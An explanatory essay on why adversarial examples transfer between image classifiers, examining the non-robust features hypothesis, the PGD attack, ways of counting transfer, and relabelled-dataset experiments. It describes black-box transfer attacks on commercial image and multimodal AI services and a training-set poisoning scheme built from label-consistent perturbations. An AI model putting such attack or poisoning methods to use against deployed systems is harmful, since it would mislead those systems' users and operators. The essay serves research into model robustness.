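# Shared non-robust features as an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models

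## Adversarial examples, transfer and non-robust features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph, and the change, or perturbation, is typically too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one neural network often fools others, including networks with a different design and different training data. This happens even though the attacker doesn't use these other networks to compute the perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that separately trained networks come to rely on the same non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile patterns in the data.

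### Computing an adversarial example

An image classifier takes a photograph as a list of numbers x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier turns x into a score for every class, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

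The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, classified correctly. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon.

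A limit on the largest change to any single number is a limit in the L∞ (L-infinity) norm. The other common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance. The size of perturbation allowed to the attacker is called the attack budget, written ε. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by the full ε, whereas under an L2 budget a large change to a few pixels leaves less for the others. The same value of ε can therefore allow very different perturbations under the two norms. For example, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. An L∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale is about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale, and a perturbation that changes every number by this amount has an L2 length of about 1.74.

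Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such faint changes can matter so much. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n. No input moves by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image, which has many.

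Their attack takes one step, adding ε times the sign of the loss gradient. The gradient is the list of slopes that gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on a version with many small steps, projected gradient descent (PGD), which has become a standard attack. With an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

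1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every number by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: wherever a number has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit, and keep it within the range of valid pixel values.
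5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ), where Π is the projection. For example, a pixel might have an original value of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the budget.

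PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

The procedure above is an untargeted attack, because it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

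### Transfer between models

The model on which the attacker computes an adversarial example is the source model; many papers say "surrogate". The separately trained model on which the attacker then tries the example is the target model, or "victim". (A target model has nothing to do with a targeted attack, despite the shared word.)

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that such examples transfer between models. The researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. For a network trained on the first half, they searched for the smallest perturbations that would make it misclassify every test image. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed images.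 Transfer to a network trained on the other half was weak, with an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers made the perturbations roughly 40% larger, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally large random noise still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. Networks with no training images in common thus shared a weakness to particular directions of change, but how much of it an experiment detects depends heavily on the size of the perturbations.

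Targeted attacks transfer much less readily than untargeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large ImageNet models, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never led the target model to predict the chosen class. Many did when they were made by attacking several source models at once. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted transfer is harder because the perturbation must convey one specific meaning to dissimilar models, while an untargeted perturbation only has to cause a mistake.

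Much of the interest in transfer comes from security. An attacker who wants to run PGD needs gradients, and therefore the model's weights, which companies often keep hidden. Transfer lets the attacker compute adversarial examples on a different model instead. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries each to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained simple models to imitate the answers, and computed adversarial examples on those models. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and the Google one 88.94%. Transfer attacks still work against current systems. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used images computed only on openly available models to mislead ten leading commercial models that take both images and text, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

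### Counting transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that also fool the target model. Papers disagree about which examples belong in the denominator, and the disagreement can move the result a long way. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images, all of which the source model classifies correctly beforehand, with these invented outcomes:

| Number of images | Target model, original image | Source model, perturbed image | Target model, perturbed image |
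|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 16 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 36 | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong |

The simplest rule divides the number of perturbed images that the target model misclassifies by the total number of images, which gives 48 out of 100, or 48%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its benchmark. In the invented case, the 48 counted as successful attacks include 20 images that the target model already misclassified before they were perturbed.

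*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) avoids this by keeping only images that both models initially classify correctly. That leaves 80 images, and the target model now misclassifies 28 of them (35%). *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires only that the target model initially classify the image correctly, which here leaves the same 80 images.

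A third rule divides by the examples that fooled the source model. The target model errs on 34 of these 50, a rate of 68%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as the most popular measure. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) combines the conditions, counting only images that both models first got right and on which the attack then fooled the source model. The target model errs on 24 of these 40, or 60%. The paper argues that any looser rule mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source. This combined rule seems the right choice for studying what two models have in common, but the first rule is more useful to an attacker who wants to know how many images will fool the target model.

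The same problem appears in real data. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack on ResNet-50, a common image network, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. It is odd for an attack to do better against a model it wasn't built on, and a rate over all images cannot show how much the two sets of errors overlap. The many-step version of the attack (PGD without the random start) fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. Because this version fooled the source model on nearly every image, the first and third rules give almost the same results.

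Measuring how often targeted attacks transfer also requires deciding whether to count any error or only classification as the chosen class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports both measures. It defines the targeted transfer rate as the share of examples assigned to the chosen class by the source model that the target model also assigns to that class.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

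Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that maps an input to a real number. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that people have no name for. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

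E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E is the average over the data distribution. With the scaling above, the average is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the feature always matches the label. A feature with a negative average becomes useful once its sign is flipped.

A useful feature is robust if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

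Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for the input x, such as all those within an L∞ budget. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value the attacker can force, so the formula takes the worst case for each input separately and then averages over inputs. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but an allowed perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label.

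*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) mentions the colour of the sky as an everyday robust feature. Shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels will not turn a grey sky blue. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provides an artificial task that illustrates a non-robust feature. The first input number equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the remaining d numbers is random noise with variance 1, centred on a small value η times the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.04, the sign of any one of these noisy numbers matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99.9% of the time.

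An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 can lower the first number's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.82, so it is a robust feature. The scaled average has a usefulness of 0.97 before the attack. The attacker shifts every noisy number by 0.08 towards the wrong label, which moves their centre from +0.04 to −0.04 times the label. The average's usefulness falls to −0.97, so the feature that was more accurate before the attack now gives the wrong answer almost every time.

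Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attacker's budget. Goh shows that for any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus the budget times a fixed measure of the feature's sensitivity. In the example, the robust usefulness of the average reaches zero at a budget of 0.04, and that of the first number at 0.90, so both features are robust against an attacker with a budget of 0.02. Goh also argues that the definition admits some features it should not.

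### The representation layer and adversarial training

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Similarly, the final step of a deep network computes, for each class, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the units of that layer, called the representation layer, as the features the network has learned. In a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 units. Treating each unit as a separate feature is partly a convention, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a random combination of units have as much in common visually as the images that most strongly activate a single unit.

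Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training changes the reward by replacing the loss on each training input with the loss on its worst permitted perturbation:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Each training round first runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, then updates θ on the perturbed images. In the artificial task, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% on attacked ones, whereas adversarial training gives 95% on both because the classifier relies on the first number. Adversarial training works less well on real images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached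 95.2% on clean images.

The perturbation size used in adversarial training is the training budget. Papers use ε for both this and the attack budget, though the two can differ. Mądry and colleagues trained models with an L∞ budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, then attacked them at many sizes. Accuracy held up or improved at attack budgets below the training budget, but on MNIST it dropped sharply just above it. Ordinary training has a training budget of zero, and a slightly robust model is trained with a small one. Such a model can still benefit from features that a larger budget would rule out. In the artificial task, the average of the noisy numbers still gives the right answer on about 98% of inputs under an attack of size 0.02, better than the first number's 95%, but at 0.08 it is wrong on nearly all of them.

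## The argument from shared features to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues get from non-robust features to transfer in a few sentences. Useful features are properties of the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from that distribution will probably learn similar ones. A perturbation that exploits the non-robust features of one classifier will then fool any other classifier that uses those features in a similar way. Tsipras and colleagues had already suggested this for their artificial task, in which every classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on the same noisy numbers. Nothing guarantees such complete overlap between real networks, so it helps to write out what the argument assumes:

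1. The data contain useful non-robust features.
2. Separately trained models learn largely the same ones.
3. Attacks succeed by moving these features.
4. The models use these features in the same direction, so that a change that counts towards a wrong class in one model also counts towards it in the other.

### What would support each premise

The existence of useful non-robust features is the easiest premise to test. If a model predicts well when only such features can help it, they must exist. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on medical images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbations added to them. On ordinary tissue images, one of these networks reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. A network that could use every feature reached 88.55%, and an adversarially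 trained one reached 76.08%, which suggests that ordinary networks gain from non-robust features.

Goh looked for non-robust features without training a network. He took photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10 and computed the main directions in which they vary. None of these directions was both useful and non-robust, but adding up many of the least robust ones produced a feature that was both. He objects to the definition of useful, non-robust features because mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition, although its predictive part is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data.

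The premise must therefore be about features that trained networks learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept Goh's point about the definition but argue that their experiments rule out his mixed features. An attack on a mixed feature would flip only its useless part. A new network trained on the attacked images, with the wrong class as the label, would then associate the useful part with that class. It would do badly on ordinary images, whereas the networks they trained this way did well.

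Researchers can study whether separately trained models learn the same features by varying the random starting weights, the training sample or the architecture and comparing what the resulting models compute internally on ordinary images. A shared data distribution makes overlap likely but doesn't ensure it, because the data may contain more useful features than a model needs. Two models could then reach the same accuracy using different features.

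Evidence on how attacks work has to come from the perturbations. If an attack changes useful features, its perturbations should contain information about the wrong class that helps to classify new, unperturbed images. There is some reason to expect two models to use a shared feature in the same direction, because a model that uses a predictive feature backwards usually loses accuracy. Comparing the wrong classes that the two models choose for the same adversarial example tests this more directly.

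### Can transfer arise this way, or does it always?

Ilyas and colleagues claim only that transfer can arise from non-robust features. They say that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes, and Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make.

Nakkiran's evidence contradicts the stronger claim that all adversarial examples exploit shared features. He modified PGD so that each step pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. With an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, these examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network not used in the attack predict the chosen class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

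This result leaves open a different universal claim, that whenever an example transfers, shared non-robust features are the reason. Examples that fail to transfer can't refute this claim. A counterexample would have to fool separately trained models through a perturbation that contains nothing useful for classifying ordinary data. Such an example wouldn't refute the modest claim, but it would make it important to know how much of the transfer seen in practice comes from features.

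### Earlier explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to similar linear weights across models. They proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. Because learning algorithms generalise, training on different subsets of the data produces roughly the same weights, and a perturbation aligned with those weights harms every model that has them.

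To test this, they computed adversarial examples on a deep network trained on MNIST digits and tested them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network behaves much less linearly because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the deep network and the linear classifier both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, chance agreement would be about 11%.

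The higher agreement with the linear classifier fits the proposal, but the RBF network's agreement is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in the network's behaviour, but it could also come from a pattern in the data that all three models had learned. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain every mistake that models share. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work found the weights of different ImageNet models are not similar. This counts against a literal reading of the proposal, though networks with quite different weights can respond to an image in the same way.

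In a linear model, the explanations based on linearity and on shared features are compatible, because a weighted sum of many pixels can itself be a useful non-robust feature. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the linearity of the models, but Ilyas and colleagues put more weight on the data. They call linearity an insufficient explanation, partly because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

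They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses, then trained a network on them with the ordinary method. Under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, this network classified 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3 on the 0–255 scale, but only from 0.7% to 2.0% at a budget of 8. Still, linearity alone does not obviously explain why changing the images helps this much at the smaller budgets.

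In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which two models are both vulnerable. For each image, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each cause a mistake. To a first approximation, a perturbation of fixed length raises the loss in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. If a cosine of α is enough to cause a mistake, the largest possible number of perpendicular directions is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. A required cosine of 0.15, for example, allows 44 directions.

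In a small fully connected MNIST network, the researchers found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled the network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper network. A random perturbation drawn from the space spanned by these directions fooled the deeper network 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, as only 2.24 of the 15.18 found on the source model transferred. The perturbations had an L2 length of up to 5, which is large for MNIST. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels would change each one by about 0.18 on a 0–1 scale.

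Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image is from each model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. An attack that goes modestly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions toward images of another class.

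Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the directions overlap because they correspond to non-robust features used by both models. The direction counts alone can't confirm this, because a direction might fool two models without helping to predict the label. Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, and shifted each digit along it towards the other class by an L2 length of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. They computed this direction without a model, and it plainly carries information about the label. However, some of the shifted images show a faint ghost of a digit, so people can sometimes see this feature, whereas most non-robust features are supposed to be invisible to them.

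### How much overlap does transfer need?

A small invented example makes the argument concrete. Take two linear classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂. An L∞ attack on the first model shifts coordinate i by −ε·y·sign(w₁ᵢ), which lowers the second model's score in favour of the correct class by

ε · Σᵢ w₂ᵢ · sign(w₁ᵢ).

The second model makes a mistake if this drop exceeds its clean score. Coordinates that the first model ignores contribute nothing to the drop, because the attacker has no reason to change them. If the two models give a coordinate weights of opposite sign, changing it to attack the first model raises the second model's score.

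Let each model use one robust coordinate with mean 2y and 100 brittle coordinates with mean 0.05y, all with weight 1. On an average input, the clean score in favour of the correct class is 2 + 100 × 0.05 = 7. With a budget of 0.1, an attack on the first model moves 101 coordinates and lowers its score by 10.1, to −3.1. If the second model shares the robust coordinate and k of the brittle ones, its score becomes

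7 − 0.1 × (1 + k) = 6.9 − 0.1k.

This is zero at k = 69, so the attack fools the second model only if the two models share at least 70 of their 100 brittle coordinates.

Real inputs vary around the average, which blurs the threshold. Suppose each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a bell-shaped distribution. Each brittle coordinate then has the same sign as the label about 60% of the time, and the share of all inputs on which the attack fools the second model is as follows:

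| Brittle coordinates shared | Second model's average score | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.1 | 94% |
| 90 | −2.1 | 85% |
| 70 | −0.1 | 52% |
| 50 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 30 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 0 | 6.9 | under 0.1% |

Attacks thus transfer only when the overlap between two models' brittle features passes a threshold. Two models can share half of these features and still show little transfer, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence that they have nothing in common. The threshold also depends on the attack budget. At a budget of 0.07, the attack only just fools the first model, and the second must share all 100 brittle coordinates to be fooled too. At 0.2, it needs to share only 35. This would help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw much more transfer when they enlarged their perturbations.

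The example also shows that an attack that fools one model may not fool another, even if both are equally vulnerable. An attacker with access to the second model's weights could lower its score to −3.1 for any value of k. Sharing every feature does not guarantee transfer either. If the second model used all the same coordinates but gave the robust one a weight of 5, its clean score would be 15 and the attack would lower it only to 4.5. Ilyas and colleagues' condition that the models use the features in a similar way therefore covers the size of the weights as well as their sign.

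Transfer can also work in only one direction. Suppose two models share no brittle coordinates, and a third uses the robust coordinate and all 200 brittle ones. An attack on the third model moves every coordinate the other two use, and takes both of them to −3.1. An attack on either of those two leaves the third at 12 − 10.1 = 1.9, still correct. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment, in which adversarial examples don't transfer between models trained on separate sets of input features, but those made for a model trained on the full set fool both.

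### Predictions

The shared-feature explanation has several consequences that experiments can check:

- A perturbation towards a wrong class should contain features that really predict that class. A new model trained on such images, with the wrong class as the label, should therefore do better than chance on ordinary images. Examples that don't transfer should teach it much less.
- The target model should tend to choose the same wrong class as the source model. If its mistakes were scattered over the other classes, the perturbation would look more like general damage to the image. A task with only two classes, like the linear example, can't test this.
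- Models made to rely on different features should fool each other less often, even if each remains vulnerable to attacks computed on itself. Tramèr and colleagues constructed an artificial task with this outcome. Because of the threshold, a small reduction in overlap may make little difference.
- Source models whose features many other models share should produce examples that transfer well, and the advantage need not hold in the opposite direction. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, hypothesise that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. If so, some adversarial training should improve a source model.
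- Architecture should affect transfer to the extent that it affects which features a model learns.

The prediction about architecture is the least specific of these. Engstrom and colleagues allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the features that cause adversarial examples, but the explanation doesn't specify which architectures can learn which features. Unless someone first finds out which features two dissimilar architectures learn, either high or low transfer between them would fit the explanation.

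### The danger of circular reasoning

The explanation can become circular. Suppose a researcher infers that two models share features because adversarial examples transfer between them. The researcher can't then use the shared features to explain the transfer, because the transfer is the only evidence that the features are shared. On this reasoning, no experiment could count against the explanation.

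*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining, meaning that two detectors started from the same already trained network. The association is not circular, since one can establish a detector's pretraining without attacking it. The paper suggests overlapping representations or non-robust cues as the reason, but acknowledges that it did not directly measure representations or gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) estimated how much each part of an image contributes to a model's prediction. It found that adversarially trained models relied more on recognisable parts of objects, and concluded that attacks on them disrupt features common to many models. This is evidence about which parts of an image the models rely on, but it doesn't establish that the perturbations fool other models by changing those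 features.

Crawford and colleagues judge whether an adversarial example uses non-robust features by measuring how well it transfers. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output on the original and perturbed images. A score of 1 means that the two outputs differ as much as those for two ordinary images from the classes in question, and a score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affected the copies. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the successful targeted examples scored below 0.1 at an L∞ budget of 3 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 0.2% at a budget of 8.

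If the score does measure feature use, weak attacks often succeed without moving useful features, whereas stronger ones nearly always move them. But the score itself measures transfer to the copies, so using it to show that feature use causes transfer would be circular. The researchers therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling another model. They checked whether a new network could learn from the examples, and whether the attack survived the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

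These checks are useful, but they compare two extreme groups and provide less evidence about examples with middling scores. The test with flips and crops can also be interpreted another way. Crawford and colleagues found that examples with low scores sit in sharp dips of the loss, where a slight change to the image undoes the attack. An example in a narrow dip might fail on another model because that model's dip is in a slightly different place, whether or not the two models share features.

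A better way to avoid the circle is to establish the overlap before measuring transfer. Researchers can compute a feature from the data alone, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the average digits, or compare two models' responses to unperturbed images. They can also train models to use different features and check whether transfer falls. One weakness of comparing responses to unperturbed images is that robust features also contribute to the similarity. Two models could respond similarly because both recognise wheels and fur, yet differ in the non-robust features that an attack exploits.

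## Whether transferring examples are the ones that teach a new model

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information about the wrong class by training new networks on images that look mislabelled to a person. They then checked whether the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

### Learning from wrong labels

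Their training set is the relabelled adversarial dataset. For CIFAR-10, they built and used it as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary images and labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the ResNet-50 for 100 steps, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and pixel values on a 0–1 scale.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, then test it on unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

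A perturbation of this length, if spread evenly, changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 levels out of 255. A perturbed photograph of a dog labeled "frog" therefore still looks like a dog, and only the perturbation connects it to that label.

The researchers chose target classes in two ways. With random targets, the label is unrelated to the object in the photograph. However, Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a little information from robust features can still leak into the perturbations. With fixed targets, every image gets the next class in the list, so dogs are labeled as frogs and ships as trucks. This is a harder test because a dog's robust features predict "frog" throughout training, and a network that learns this rule will misclassify ordinary dogs.

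| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal classes, and adversarial perturbations there were limited to an L2 norm of 3.

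With fixed targets, two rules fit the training labels. A network could identify the visible object and predict the next class, or predict the class that the perturbation indicates. On ordinary test images, the first rule gives the next class and the second gives the correct class, so the network's predictions indicate which rule it mostly learned. On CIFAR-10, it predicted the correct class for 43.7% of images and the next class for 16.2%. The non-robust features therefore had more influence, even though the robust ones also predicted the training labels.

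As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the same datasets with an adversarially trained source network. An attack of this size rarely changes such a network's prediction, so the perturbations should contain little information about the target class. Test accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, the new network assigned 65.5% of test images to the class after the correct one. Small perturbations and wrong labels are therefore not enough to produce the effect.

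The main result has held up. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks reached 55% accuracy when trained on random targets and 44% when trained on fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton and colleagues used random targets on five sets of medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them, including 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. They did not use fixed targets, so their experiment doesn't put non-robust features in conflict with robust ones.

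Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target result also implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose an attacker perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place, so that someone checking the training set by eye would see nothing wrong. By symmetry, a network trained on these images should give the previous class for 43.7% of ordinary test images, for example by classifying cats as birds.

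### Why learning alone doesn't explain transfer

The new networks didn't fail on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have changed something that predicts the class in those images. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the result would have been different if adversarial examples were only flaws in the source network. Suppose the source network gives a large weight to an image property that has no connection to the class in natural photographs. An attacker can exploit that weight, and a new network trained on the attacked images will learn to rely on the same property. It will then fail on ordinary images, where the property is useless.

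This result supports two premises of the shared-feature explanation, that useful non-robust features exist and that attacks change them. It is weaker evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features, because the perturbations contained features that the source network used and there was little else for the new network to learn.

Eric Wallace, commenting on the original paper, raised the related concern that the new network might be learning to imitate the source network, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the source's weights. They argued that if it is copying the source's features, that is what they hypothesized. For example, a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network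 trained on its labels would learn the same association, which would help it recognize real frogs.

I find this a good answer to the claim that the features are useless, but it doesn't settle the question about transfer.

In a transfer attack, the target model has learned nothing from the source model, so any features the two share must come from their separate training.

### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues trained VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 networks on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50. They plotted each network's test accuracy against how often adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. The accuracies lie between 25% and 50% and the transfer rates between 60% and 100%. VGG-16 is at the low end of both and ResNet-50 at the high end. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks misclassify only about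 5% of clean images, so including or excluding those images when calculating the transfer rates could not produce a spread this wide.

Another version, suggested by Nakkiran, uses targeted attacks and counts a success only when the target model predicts the chosen class. Transfer rates were between 0% and 80%, and the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were again easier to fool. This version tests the explanation better, because a perturbation can cause some mistake without containing features of a particular class.

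The shared-feature explanation predicts this pattern, because an architecture that readily learns ResNet-50's non-robust features from relabelled images should also tend to learn them from ordinary ones. But with only five points, a correlation of 0.88 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about one time in twenty even if the two measures were unrelated. One of the five points is for transfer between two networks of the same design, and without it the correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be equally surprising. The architectures are also not independent, since ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 belong to the same family and DenseNet also has connections that skip layers.

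Other properties of the architectures could produce the same pattern. VGG-16 might be worse at learning from contradictory labels, whatever features they involve, and might also need larger perturbations before it makes a mistake. A network's general similarity to ResNet-50 is harder to rule out as an explanation. A network with a similar design could be better at learning from ResNet-50's perturbations and also have similar loss gradients, so that attacks transfer for reasons that have little to do with useful features.

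Repeating the experiment with each architecture as the source would partly address this. If VGG-16 learned best from images made with VGG-16, its low position in the original plot could not come from a general weakness at learning. But similarity between source and target could still be the cause. Keeping the architecture the same and changing the adversarial examples would avoid that problem.

### Removing what other networks share

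Nakkiran's non-transferring examples do this. He suspected that ordinary PGD picks up features of the target class because they lie along the gradient. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid such features, he had the attack minimise

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the source network, t the target class, y the correct class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The first term pushes the source towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the others on the correct one.

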